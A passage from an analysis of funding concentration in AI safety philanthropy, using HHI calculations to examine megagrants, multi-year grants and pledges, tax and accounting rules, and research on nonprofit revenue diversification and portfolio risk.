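Those totals almost certainly leave the grant out. The estimate appeared before Open Philanthropy announced the grant and doesn't mention it. Its method would also have missed the grant, because for companies and for OpenAI it multiplied the estimated number of safety researchers by roughly $300,000. It put the safety staff at OpenAI and Google Brain at 0.5 to 1.5 full-time researchers, so even at the upper end the cost was far below $10 million a year.

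Adding the grant to the forecast gives very different pictures of the same year:

| Treatment of the OpenAI grant | Total for 2017 ($ million) | Grant's share of the total | Lowest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 10.5 | 0% | not known |
| One year's $10 million | 20.5 | 49% | 0.24 |
| The full $30 million | 40.5 | 74% | 0.55 |

The last column is the square of the grant's share. The true HHI would be higher because Open Philanthropy also funded other AI safety work and the remaining funders' shares would add to the index.

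There is a good argument for leaving out most of the grant. It was general support, and Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work at the time was about advancing AI research, not safety. If safety took up only a small part of OpenAI's budget, the table could count the same share of the grant. But Open Philanthropy made the grant to reduce risks from AI and recorded it under that heading, so someone asking how it spent its AI safety budget would count all of it. This problem hardly arises with Resolution, whose whole purpose is alignment research.

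The two grants also differ in how much the recipients depended on them. Open Philanthropy said it was often hesitant to provide too much of one organization's funding, but it was comfortable giving OpenAI a large sum partly because OpenAI had other substantial sources of money. Nine years later, Open Philanthropy was the sole initial funder of an organization that received more than five times as much as OpenAI had.

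### How American tax law deals with large gifts

US tax authorities have long had to judge whether a charity depends on too few donors, and their rules include three ways of dealing with a very large gift. A charity that passes the *public-support test* generally avoids the stricter rules for private foundations. The version of the test for most charities that rely on donations, in section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) of the tax code, requires at least a third of a charity's support to come from the public or from government. A charity that falls short can still qualify with 10 percent of its support from these sources if other facts show that it is publicly supported.

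The test adds up support over five years, the current one and the four before it, so a single unusual year counts for less. Gifts from one donor count as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support over those five years, although the total includes those gifts in full. This cap generally doesn't apply to money from government or from other publicly supported charities.

Finally, a charity can leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation completely. Under Treasury regulations, the gift must be substantial, come from a disinterested donor, and have been attracted by the charity's public support. It must also be unusual or unexpected in size and endanger the charity's status if counted.

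A hypothetical charity receives $10 million over five years, $8 million from one donor and $20,000 from each of a hundred others. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the total, or $200,000. The small gifts count in full, at $2 million, and the large donor adds $200,000. Public support is therefore $2.2 million, or 22 percent, which is below the one-third threshold. If the $8 million qualifies as an unusual grant, it is excluded and the total falls to $2 million. The cap falls to $40,000, every remaining gift is below it, and public support rises to 100 percent.

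An analyst who removes a megagrant from a concentration index makes a similar choice, with less guidance about when it is justified. Regulators also consider whether the charity had already attracted public support before the gift arrived, which they can do because the test is about one charity's income. The three methods carry over to a whole field better than the thresholds do. The thresholds test whether one recipient has a broad base of support, so they would mean little for a field, where the question is how much the funders differ.

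### Comparing the remedies

For AI safety funding, the methods give these results for 2026:

| Method | Top-donor share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All grants in full | 54.0% | 0.330 |
| Resolution left out | 49.6% | 0.292 |
| Resolution, Redwood and Epoch left out | 45.2% | 0.258 |
| Each grant capped at $100 million | 52.5% | 0.316 |
| Each grant capped at $50 million | 50.0% | 0.295 |
| 2025 and 2026 pooled | 58.3% | 0.369 |

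Leaving out the largest grant is simple and shows readers how much it affects the result. But it's hard to know how many grants to leave out, and an analyst could choose the number that gives the result they prefer. Coefficient Giving also describes a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and one of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. If the $1 billion includes both, removing them along with the Resolution grant lowers the HHI to 0.258. Removing grants also treats funders unequally, because Coefficient has named its largest grants but the OpenAI Foundation hasn't published a list, so analysts can't remove the foundation's largest grants.

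A cap keeps every grant in the table but counts only part of the largest ones. The two caps in the table affect only the three grants just mentioned, though Coefficient may have made other large grants that it hasn't disclosed. Applying a cap properly requires a complete list of every funder's grants, which doesn't exist for 2026. A funder could also get around a cap, even by accident, by splitting a large grant into smaller ones. Under a $50 million cap, four $40 million grants to the same organization would count in full, but less than a third of a single $160 million grant would count. The organization would receive the same amount either way and depend on Coefficient just as much.

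Pooling several years avoids having to single out particular grants, but it works less well in a field growing this quickly. The 2026 forecast makes up 77 percent of the two-year total, so Resolution still raises the pooled HHI from 0.340 to 0.369, about three-quarters of its effect on 2026 alone. Averaging the two yearly indices instead gives each year equal weight and produces 0.435, which is higher than either pooled figure.

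A multi-year window is also slow to reflect real changes in funding. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025, so its share is 13 percent in 2026 but 10 percent in the pooled table. If a large funder collapsed, as FTX did, its past gifts would still count in a five-year window long after grantees had lost the money.

A median goes further and can remove a megagrant's effect completely. With only two yearly figures, the median equals the average, but with monthly figures it would be more useful and also more drastic. Assuming even giving, as above, and spreading Coefficient's other commitments equally over the remaining months, the median monthly HHI for 2026 would be 0.26. August would have no effect on it, although that month contains 35 percent of everything Coefficient expects to commit that year. The median grant size describes a typical grant, not who provides the money.

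All of these remedies, apart from reporting both versions, assume that very large grants are exceptions, which was fair in 2025 but may no longer be. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Manifund's counts for two of its funds imply an average grant of $1.8 million in 2025 and $3.3 million so far in 2026, even though the 2026 lists leave out Resolution and the new Redwood grant. The average could still fall as Coefficient adds smaller grants to the lists.

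Coefficient is also inviting more requests of this size. Its Project Tailwind, which looks for founders of new AI safety organizations, offers a "scale" tier of $20 million to more than $200 million. It seems best to report the index with all grants included as the main result, with the figure excluding Resolution next to it. If Coefficient makes five grants of $160 million in 2027, an index that excludes them or caps them at $50 million could fall even as the field came to depend more heavily on Coefficient.

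## Handling grants that run for several years

Coefficient Giving's $68 million grant to Epoch AI runs for three years, and an analyst can enter it in a yearly table in three ways. The analyst can count the whole $68 million in 2026, when it was promised, or count each payment in the year it is made. An analyst who knows the grant's length but not its payment dates can spread the sum evenly over its term.

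Coefficient hasn't published a payment schedule. If the term begins in October 2026 and Coefficient pays in three equal yearly instalments, the amounts in $ million are:

| Method | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By commitments | 68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By payments | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 0 |
| Spread evenly by month | 5.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 17.0 |

Spreading a grant over several years is a way to estimate when the recipient uses the money, which can be long after receiving it. GiveWell once described a plan by Coefficient to give it $300 million in one year to spend over three years. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, regardless of when the money is transferred.

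### How a steady field can look unsteady

The four funders in the earlier toy field, A, B, C and D, pay 60, 20, 10 and 10 a year. A promises its money in advance, 180 every third year. The other three promise each year what they pay that year.

| | A | B | C | D | Top-donor share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any year, by payments | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60% | 0.42 |
| Year 1, by commitments | 180 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 82% | 0.68 |
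| Year 2, by commitments | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.375 |
| Year 3, by commitments | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.375 |
| All three years pooled, by commitments | 180 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60% | 0.42 |

Measured by commitments, concentration fell by 45 percent from year 1 to year 2, and B became the largest funder. Grantees would have noticed no change, because they received the same amounts from the same funders in both years.

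Pooling the three years restores 0.42, whereas averaging the three yearly indices gives 0.48.

Pooling works here because any three years in a row contain exactly one of A's promises. A two-year window contains one promise or none, so the HHI is 0.51 or 0.375 depending on where the window starts. A longer window doesn't necessarily help, since four years contain one promise or two, which gives an HHI of 0.36 or 0.51. If some grants run for two years and others for three, the shortest window that fits both is six years, and few people want a six-year average of a field that has changed so much.

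Real funders' yearly totals usually vary less than funder A's. Coefficient made more than 200 grants in 2025, and when a funder renews some of its grants every year, the peaks and troughs partly cancel. The distortion is worst when a few large grants make up much of a funder's total.

Even when the window is as long as the grants, payments and commitments can give different results if a funder's grants grow. Suppose A's promise doubles at its first renewal, from 180 to 360, so that it pays 60 a year for three years and then 120 a year. In years 2 to 4, A pays 240 in total (60, 60 and 120), but the window includes the whole new promise of 360. The pooled HHI is 0.49 by payments and 0.59 by commitments.

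In a steady field, the money that A promised before the window and pays during it equals the money it promises during the window and pays later. When A's promises grow, the second amount is larger, and pooled commitments overstate A's share. This applies to Coefficient Giving, which committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

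### Four grants from Coefficient

Four of Coefficient's large recent grants have a published term:

| Recipient | Year of the promise | Amount ($ million) | Term | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 2025 | 28.7 | 3 years | 9.6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 2025 | 25.6 | 3 years | 8.5 |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | More than 70 | 2 years | 35 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 68 | 3 years | 22.7 |

FAR.AI is a nonprofit that does technical safety research and runs events for the field. The details of its grant come from Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which reproduces the funder's description. Good Ventures lists the BlueDot grant's term as three years.

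There is some evidence of an actual payment to Epoch. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026. Three times that is $68.2 million, close to the $68 million that Coefficient had announced the month before. The October sum is also too small to be the whole renewal, because Coefficient Giving describes the renewal as more than double its previous four years of support, and its earlier grants on Epoch's list add up to about $25 million.

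Epoch has probably listed the first of three equal yearly instalments, since the amount closely matches one third of $68 million. This is an inference, because Epoch doesn't label the entry as an instalment and has listed a multi-year grant in full before. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* describes a grant of $4,132,488 over two years, and Epoch's list has exactly that sum in a single entry. If the new entry is an instalment, either Epoch changed its practice or Coefficient divided the renewal into separate yearly grants.

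Sources can also disagree about the year a grant was committed. Epoch dates the older grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures dates it to February 2025. A table of 2025 commitments would include all $4.1 million or none of it, depending on which date the analyst uses.

### Recomputing 2025 and 2026

The recalculation below assumes that each grant is paid in equal yearly instalments, starting in the year it was promised. It also assumes that Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 includes the FAR.AI and BlueDot grants, and that the $1 billion for 2026 includes the Redwood and Epoch grants.

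For 2025, FAR.AI and BlueDot then count for $18.1 million instead of $54.3 million. Taking out the later instalments is only half of the correction, however, because money promised in earlier years also falls due. The same two organizations had smaller grants from 2024 that were still running:

- $2.16 million over three years to FAR.AI (Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*)
- $1.8 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and $1.7 million over three for its coworking space (Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*)
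- $2.47 million over two years to BlueDot (Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*)

Together they add $3.4 million to 2025, and Coefficient's row comes to $376 million. The calculation leaves out the older Epoch grant because Epoch and Good Ventures give different dates for it. Including it would raise the row by $2 million if Epoch's date is right, or lower it by the same amount if Good Ventures' date is right.

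Spreading the Redwood and Epoch grants over their terms removes $80.3 million from the 2026 total. The second instalments for FAR.AI and BlueDot add $18.1 million, and the remaining 2024 grants add another $1.3 million, which brings the total to $939 million.

These changes are small, but the four grants are not the only ones that run for more than a year. Coefficient also recommended $11.5 million over two years for a think tank, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Another $6.65 million over two years went to FAR.AI's events (Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*). Spreading these two grants as well would move about $9 million from 2025 to 2026. The Resolution grant can't be spread until someone publishes its term.

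A crude assumption shows roughly how much a full correction might matter. If all of Coefficient's safety grants ran for two years, with half paid in the year of the promise and half in the next, its payments in 2026 would be half of the $351 million from 2025 plus half of the $1 billion for 2026, or about $676 million. Its payments in 2025 would be half of the $168 million from 2024 plus half of the $351 million, or about $260 million.

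| Treatment of Coefficient's grants | Top-donor share, 2025 | HHI, 2025 | Top-donor share, 2026 | HHI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the year of the promise | 72.2% | 0.541 | 54.0% | 0.330 |
| Four grants spread, earlier instalments added | 70.5% | 0.519 | 52.4% | 0.316 |
| All spread over two years | 62.3% | 0.423 | 44.2% | 0.252 |

The choice of how to date grants greatly changes the level of the HHI but has little effect on its trend, which is a fall of about 40 percent from 2025 to 2026 in every row. It is much less certain that Coefficient provides more than half of the field's money in 2026, because its share falls to 44 percent if most of its grants run for two years.

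But the last row probably understates Coefficient's share, because it counts the other funders' promises in full. The OpenAI Foundation probably also pays out its grants long after promising them. Manifund cites a report from late September 2026 that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs but had paid out nearly $200 million. If the same proportion held for its AI safety work, the $250 million in its row would be about $67 million if we counted payments instead of promises. Using that figure and spreading Coefficient's grants over two years gives a top-donor share of 50 percent and an HHI of 0.29.

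Manifund's table mixes the methods. Coefficient's row shows the full amounts promised, Manifund's own row shows donations made on its platform, and the GTR AI Safety Fund's row shows a rough yearly share of a long pledge. A funder that promises money far ahead therefore looks larger relative to the others than it would if funding were dated the same way in every row.

### Pledges without a schedule

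The German technology investor Jan Beckers made the GTR pledge of €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026. That is €7–17 million a year, and Manifund records about $10 million for 2026.

Even the low end may be too high for 2026, because the fund launched on 14 September. If it gave money at an even rate from that date, it would give €2–5 million by the end of December. Entering the whole pledge for 2026 would overstate its giving by much more. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, the pledge would be $57.5 million, which would move GTR from eleventh place in the table to seventh and lower the 2026 HHI from 0.330 to 0.314, even though no additional grants had been made.

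Beckers has promised this money to his own foundation's program, and no research group can put it in a budget yet. When the fund makes grants, those will be commitments in the usual sense. A table that includes the pledge in 2026 and the grants in later years would count the same euros twice.

The Hewlett Foundation (2026) has made a looser promise, saying it "aims to provide" $100 million through 2031 for work on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum computing, with an emphasis on security. It had announced $10 million in exploratory grants in February 2026 and planned another $10 million for the rest of the year.

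Hewlett has no row in Manifund's table. Adding the $20 million of exploratory grants would lower the 2026 HHI to 0.323, and adding the full $100 million would lower it to 0.299. Both figures assume that all of the money counts as AI safety, which is too generous. Protecting power grids against AI-enabled attacks might count, but quantum computing wouldn't. Until Hewlett publishes its grants by subject, it seems better to mention the initiative in a note and leave it out of the total.

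For pledges like these, a table of commitments should include only the grants the funder has made. A forecast can show a low and a high yearly figure, and for GTR the choice between them barely affects the index.

### What accounts and tax returns record

Audited accounts do not consistently follow either commitments or payments. Under US rules, a nonprofit records an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it (O'Reilly's *Case Study 5*). A promise is conditional if the recipient must overcome some barrier and the donor can otherwise take the money back or refuse to pay. The recipient records a conditional promise as income only when it meets the condition (KPMG's *FASB clarifies how NFPs and others account for grants*).

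Suppose a nonprofit is promised $30 million, payable at $10 million a year. When it records the income depends on whether the promise is conditional, even if the cash arrives on the same days. If the promise is unconditional, the nonprofit records roughly $30 million in the first year and nothing from this grant in the next two. If each later payment depends on a hiring target, it records $10 million at once and another $10 million each time it meets a target.

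Telling conditional grants from unconditional ones takes some judgement. According to Sikich, an accounting firm, a right to get the money back doesn't make a grant conditional unless the agreement also sets a barrier. If ambiguous wording leaves it unclear whether a grant is unconditional, accountants treat it as conditional. According to ASAE's *How New Guidance Affects Accounting for Contributions and Grants*, a recipient that gets the money before meeting the condition books it as a liability. A conditional grant can therefore enter income after both the promise and the payment.

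The $52 million of Resolution's grant that depends on hiring and computing needs may well fall under this rule. An analyst who wants the full amount committed would have to look in the notes to the accounts, where nonprofits must disclose conditional contributions not yet recorded as income.

The funders' side is a little clearer. American private foundations file a tax return called Form 990-PF, which lists the grants they paid during the year separately from those they approved for future payment. In a 2004 guide, the Forum of Regional Associations of Grantmakers advises whoever signs the return to check that one column of the spending summary uses the cash method, which counts money when the foundation pays it out.

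The two lists add up to a year's commitments only if no older grants are still running. If funder A from the toy field filed this return, it would report 60 paid in year 1 and 120 approved for later years, which correctly adds up to the 180 it promised. In year 2 it would report another 60 paid, although it promised nothing that year. An analyst has to subtract payments on earlier promises, which requires the returns from previous years.

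Returns for 2026 aren't due until 2027, and they will cover only part of the table. Macroscopic is Swiss, for example, and GTR's foundation is German.

Grant databases tend to record commitments, but the amount of a grant can change after its listed date. Good Ventures dates one of the FAR.AI grants above to April 2024 but notes that the amount changed in July 2025. The amount of the August 2024 BlueDot grant changed in February 2025. An analyst who downloads the list today will find both revisions under 2024, although the funder decided on them in 2025. Keeping a dated copy of the list is the only easy way to see when money was added or removed.

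The OECD, the intergovernmental organization that compiles statistics on official aid to poorer countries, deals with this problem by publishing both commitments and disbursements. It counts a commitment when a government takes on a firm written obligation, generally for the full amount however long the payments take, and a disbursement when the government releases the money. Readers can then see whether governments promised a lot in a given year but paid little, or the reverse. Nobody appears to publish both figures for AI safety philanthropy.

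### Which date for which question

Payments are the better measure of how much the field depends on a funder now. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it would grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. Much of the money for those salaries comes from the three-year grant that Coefficient promised in 2025. If Coefficient promised FAR.AI nothing further in 2026, a table of commitments would show no support from Coefficient in the year the new staff started work. A table of payments would show about $10 million from the 2025 grant alone. Where payment dates are unpublished, spreading each grant over its term is a reasonable substitute.

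Commitments are better evidence than payments of what donors want to fund today. Coefficient's payments in 2026 include instalments on grants it chose in 2024, when it gave the field less than a fifth of what it now plans to give. Recent commitments are therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to start an organization, or to a new donor looking for work that others neglect.

The difference between counting commitments and counting payments would matter most if Coefficient stopped making grants. If it stopped in January 2027 but honored its existing promises, its new commitments would drop to zero at once, while the four grants to FAR.AI, BlueDot, Redwood and Epoch would still pay about $76 million in 2027 and $23 million in 2028. An index based on payments could show Coefficient as a major funder for a year or more after it had left. These payments would also give the four organizations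 time to look for other funding, if Coefficient could still make them. When FTX collapsed in 2022, some of its grantees lost money it had promised them.

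## What research on nonprofit revenue does with the same index

Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source, presumably because they think this makes them safer. Nonprofit finance researchers have tested that belief since the early 1990s, mostly with the HHI. They apply it to a single organization's income instead of a whole field's funders, and call the result *revenue concentration*.

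The economists Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang introduced this use of the index in 1991. According to Qu (2016), in *Two Essays on Nonprofit Finance*, they defined a financially vulnerable nonprofit as one that would probably cut its services as soon as a financial shock hit it. They proposed four warning signs:

- low net assets, which leave little to fall back on
- concentrated revenue, which leaves few other sources if one fails
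- low administrative costs, which leave little to cut except services
- a small surplus or a loss

Anyone can calculate all four from a nonprofit's Form 990 tax return. 990 Finder's online tool, *Tuckman-Chang Vulnerability Assessment*, calculates them automatically and shows a score if it has data for at least three.

The four signs are poor predictors of financial trouble, though. Keating and colleagues, in *Assessing Financial Vulnerability in the Nonprofit Sector* (2005), compared them with two models for forecasting corporate bankruptcy. One of the corporate models explained nonprofits' financial trouble better, but none of the models predicted it effectively, even when combined.

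### Types of income instead of donors

Revenue concentration is also the sum of squared shares, but each share is the fraction of an organization's income from one type of source. Suppose a charity receives $500,000 in donations, $300,000 in government grants, $150,000 in fees and $50,000 from investments. Its shares are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and its HHI is 0.365.

This calculation ignores the number of donors within each type. A charity that gets $1 million from a single foundation has an HHI of 1, and so does a charity that gets $100 from each of 10,000 people. If the index were calculated by donor, the second charity's HHI would be 0.0001. The first charity could close if the foundation's board stopped funding it, while the second would lose only 0.01% of its revenue if one donor left.

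An AI safety group funded entirely by equal grants from Coefficient, Longview and SFF would also score 1, although its HHI by funder would be 0.33. So revenue concentration can't show whether a group funded entirely by grants depends too much on one funder.

### How the number of categories changes the index

Researchers have counted from three to nineteen types of income, mostly depending on what their data contained, according to *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016). A common version has only three types and counts government grants as contributions. In that version, the HHI of the charity with four types of income rises from 0.365 to 0.665, with no change in its finances.

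Merging types can also hide a difference between two organizations. In an example from Chikoto and colleagues, organization A gets $1, $49 and $50 from three sources, and organization B gets $25, $25 and $50. With the sources kept separate, A's HHI is 0.490 and B's is 0.375. If an analyst merges the first two sources, both have an HHI of 0.50. As with funders, merging two sources with shares a and b adds 2ab to the index, which is 0.125 for B but about 0.01 for A.

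To see how much this matters in practice, Chikoto and colleagues used digitized tax returns from 1998 to 2003. They calculated four versions of the index for 103,701 American nonprofits:

| Number of types | Types of income | Median diversification score | Equivalent HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Contributions, program revenue, investment income | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 4 | The same, with government grants separate | 0.29 | 0.78 |
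| 7 | The seven most common types in the sample | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 13 | All thirteen income lines | 0.36 | 0.67 |

The diversification score rises as the HHI falls. Its formula is (1 − HHI) / (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of income types. The score is 0 if all income is of one type and 1 if every type contributes equally. The last column shows the medians converted back to the HHI.

Because the formula includes n, the diversification score can change even when an organization's income stays in the same categories. A charity with half its income from private donations and half from program fees has an HHI of 0.50 whether there are three revenue types or thirteen, as long as each half stays in one category. Its diversification score is 0.75 with three types and 0.54 with thirteen.

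### How far the results changed

Chikoto and colleagues then tested whether each version of the score predicted how much a nonprofit's revenue grew between 1998 and 2003. They used the 1998 score, so later growth can't have caused it. They also accounted for other differences between nonprofits, including age, revenue, overhead costs, field of work and state.

The table shows the difference in five-year growth between a completely diversified nonprofit and a completely concentrated one. A value of −0.10 means the diversified nonprofit's growth was 10 percentage points lower. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

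| Group | 3 types | 4 types | 7 types | 13 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nonprofits | 0.004 | −0.006 | −0.077* | −0.078* |
| Several kinds of donation income | −0.066* | −0.096* | −0.149* | −0.159* |
| Several kinds of earned income | −0.104* | −0.167* | −0.168* | −0.201* |
| Several kinds of investment income | 0.030 | −0.050 | −0.399* | −0.450* |

Across all nonprofits, a researcher who sorted income into three or four types would conclude that diversification was unrelated to growth, but sorting the same income into seven or thirteen types would lead them to conclude that diversified nonprofits grew more slowly.

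Even the second result is small in practical terms. Few organizations are at either extreme of the thirteen-type score. A more typical difference of one standard deviation, 0.26, corresponds to about 2 percentage points of growth over five years in which the median nonprofit grew by 25 percent. The full statistical model explained only about 3 percent of the variation in growth.

The researchers also measured volatility as how far an organization's 2003 revenue was from the level predicted by its own average and that year's general conditions. Across all nonprofits, none of the four versions showed a significant link between diversification and volatility. Among nonprofits with several kinds of earned income, diversification went with higher volatility in every version, and the estimate was about three times as large with thirteen types as with three.

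Chikoto and colleagues write that, for nonprofits with several kinds of investment income, the direction of the link changed when they used more types. That claim relies on a value of −0.064 in their summary table, but the detailed table has +0.064, so the reversal may be a misprint. Neither value is statistically significant.

The three smaller groups are also less precise than they look, because the researchers defined them by the number of income lines, not the amounts. A nonprofit with one large donation line and two tiny lines of earned income would belong to the earned-income group.

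Using more revenue types doesn't necessarily add relevant detail, either. The thirteen-type version separates interest from dividends, although both may come from the same investment account, but it still puts the single foundation and the 10,000 small donors in the same category.

### Whether diversified nonprofits have steadier income

Carroll and Stater (2009) used three types of income and found that American nonprofits with more diversified revenue had less volatile revenue. Chikoto and colleagues used the same three types and the same definition of volatility, but found no link between diversification and volatility in their full sample. The conflict suggests that the effect is too small or too variable to appear in every large sample, but it doesn't show that Carroll and Stater were wrong, because Chikoto and colleagues had outcomes for only one year.

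One reason may be that it matters which type of income replaces which. Suppose one charity gets 70 percent of its income from fees and another gets 70 percent from investments, and both get the rest from donations. If donations rise to 40 percent of each charity's income, both HHIs fall from 0.58 to 0.52, even though one charity replaced fees and the other replaced investment income.

Mayer and colleagues, in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* (2014), found that the effects of diversifying depend on which kind of income donations replace. Replacing earned income with donations reduced both volatility and expected revenue. Replacing investment income with donations, for the same increase in diversification, reduced volatility but raised expected revenue. Two charities can therefore have the same HHI, but the one that relies on fees may have to give up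 some income to become more stable, while the one that relies on investments may not.

Diversification may also help nonprofits less in a crisis, when they most need stable revenue. In *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility* (2025), Choi followed US nonprofits from 2004 to 2012 and found that diversification lowered volatility in normal years, but that the effect weakened during the Great Recession. Government grants and program fees made revenue more stable, while investment income made it more volatile, especially during the recession.

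Choi's results also differed by field. Education, health care and human service organizations got no significant benefit from diversification. Diversification at first helped arts organizations and those working for public and social benefit, but the advantage disappeared in the recession, and afterwards diversification was associated with less stability.

### Growth, profit and efficiency

Organizations want growth as well as steady income, and some research on growth favors concentration. Chikoto and Neely found in 2014 that nonprofits with more concentrated revenue built up their financial capacity faster. But their results varied with the number of income types, which led to the larger comparison two years later.

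Another study, which Qu describes, covered 144 nonprofits that had reached at least $50 million in annual revenue since 1970. Most had grown by concentrating on one source that suited their work. This helps explain how large nonprofits grew, but it's weak evidence that concentration is a good strategy, because organizations that concentrated on one source and collapsed when they lost it would not be among the 144.

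The Nonprofit Finance Fund, which lends to and advises nonprofits, reported in the magazine Nonprofit Quarterly that a second major type of income improved profitability but a third did not. The fund examined tax returns for 2000 to 2005 from 1,085 youth organizations in five states, all with annual expenses above $1 million. It counted major types of income instead of calculating an HHI, and it measured profitability as the growth in net assets divided by total expenses.

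Organizations with one major type of income had profitability of 2.5 to 4.3 percent, depending on the year, and those with two had 3.7 to 7.2 percent. With three types, profitability fell, in some cases below the level for one. According to the fund, fees and contracts often don't cover the full cost of a service, so a nonprofit needs fundraising to fill the gap, but a third line of business adds costs and complexity.

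The main source of income mattered more than the number of sources. The median organization that relied on donations or private fees had a margin of almost 5 percent, compared with 2 to 3 percent for those that relied on government. Organizations funded by donations typically held nine months of cash and investments, compared with less than two for those funded by government. Two nonprofits with the same revenue concentration could therefore have very different amounts of time to find new money.

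The relationship between revenue concentration and efficiency may be U-shaped. *Does Revenue Concentration Really Bring Organizational Efficiency?* (2023) examined data from Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, and found that organizations were most efficient when their revenue was either fully diverse or fully concentrated. If other nonprofits follow the same pattern, a study that fits a straight line could find that concentration helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on where most of its organizations lie on the curve. But building houses is a fairly uniform activity, so the same curve may not hold for research groups.

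### What the combined evidence shows

Hung and Hager's meta-analysis (2019) combined 296 results from 40 studies and found a small positive link between diversification and financial health. Each study contributed more than seven results on average, and results from the same study usually share data, so the 296 results are not independent. One way to deal with this is to treat each study as a cluster of data, as Hung (2019) does in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, a related dissertation on nonprofits' commercial income.

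Hung and Hager note in a summary for Nonprofit Quarterly that "financial health" can mean revenue growth, volatility, assets, operating margin or survival. If diversification makes income steadier but slows growth, the average effect across these outcomes could be close to zero even though both effects are real.

Hung and Hager consider the arguments for and against diversification about evenly balanced. Having several revenue sources gives an organization more flexibility and independence, and can make it better known in its community. But each source takes time and money to manage, and a new one can reduce income from an existing one. In their example, a museum visitor buys a book that earns the museum $15, feels that this is enough support, and doesn't make a $150 donation.

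AI safety groups that cap Coefficient's share of their budget may see the reverse, since raising money elsewhere lets them accept more from Coefficient. In either case, an analyst can't work out the effect of a new funder by adding its grant to the table and leaving everything else unchanged.

### The objection from portfolio theory

The most serious objection to the HHI as a measure of financial risk comes from investment theory. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed that the risk of a set of investments depends on how much each one fluctuates and on whether they rise and fall together. The HHI includes neither, so money split equally among a hundred stocks has a low HHI even if the stocks all fall together and protect the investor little better than one would.

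The economist Bruce Kingma applied this reasoning to nonprofits in 1993. Suppose a charity gets a share k of its income from government (G) and the rest from donations (D). The variance of its total income, which measures how much the total fluctuates, is

Var(total) = k² × Var(G) + (1 − k)² × Var(D) + 2k(1 − k) × Cov(G, D)

The first two terms contain the squared shares that make up the HHI, each multiplied by a measure of how much that source fluctuates. The last term contains the covariance, which is positive if the two sources tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls.

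A simplified case shows exactly when the HHI measures risk. Suppose that every source fluctuates by the same percentage, with variance v, and that every pair of sources has the same correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the sources move independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they move in lockstep. The squared shares add up to the HHI. The products of different shares add up to 1 − HHI, because all the products together equal the square of the total share, which is 1. Therefore:

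Var(total) = v × [HHI + r × (1 − HHI)]

If r is 0, the variance is v times the HHI, so halving the HHI halves the variance. If r is 1, the HHI cancels out and diversification gives no protection. The next table applies this to the AI safety funders and shows how much the field's total funding would fluctuate, measured by the standard deviation, compared with a field that had a single funder.

| Correlation between funders | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Reduction |
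|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

The HHI falls by the same amount from 2025 to 2026 in every row. Whether that fall makes the field's income noticeably steadier depends on the correlation, which nobody has measured for these funders.

### Two equal funders with the same stock

Suppose a field receives $100 million a year and each funder gives a fixed percentage of its wealth. Some funders hold only stock in one AI company, and others hold only government bonds. The stock then loses 60 percent of its value while the bonds keep theirs.

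| Funders | HHI | Giving after the crash ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One gives 100, from stock | 1.00 | 40 |
| Two give 50 each, both from stock | 0.50 | 40 |
| Two give 50 each, one from stock and one from bonds | 0.50 | 70 |
| One gives 90 from bonds, one gives 10 from stock | 0.82 | 94 |

Two equal funders that hold the same stock protect a field from the crash no better than one. The last field is the safest, although its funding is much more concentrated than that of the two above it.

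The second funder in the second row still offers some protection, because half of the money remains if one of the two changes its mind about AI safety. The HHI is better suited to risks like this, which affect funders one at a time, than to a crash that affects them together.

A rough check for the actual funders is to count those with the same exposure as a single funder. Coefficient, SFF and the OpenAI Foundation are the rows linked to the donors Chen suspected of being exposed to AI valuations. Combining them gives an HHI of 0.630 for 2025 and 0.522 for 2026, a fall of 17 percent, compared with 39 percent when the three are counted separately.

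This grouping overstates the exposure in those rows by assuming that all of the money depends on AI companies. It also leaves out any exposure among Longview's donors, which could be large. But if the main worry is a fall in AI valuations, much of the apparent diversification in 2026 comes from a new funder exposed to the same risk as the old ones.

### Testing the HHI against measured risk

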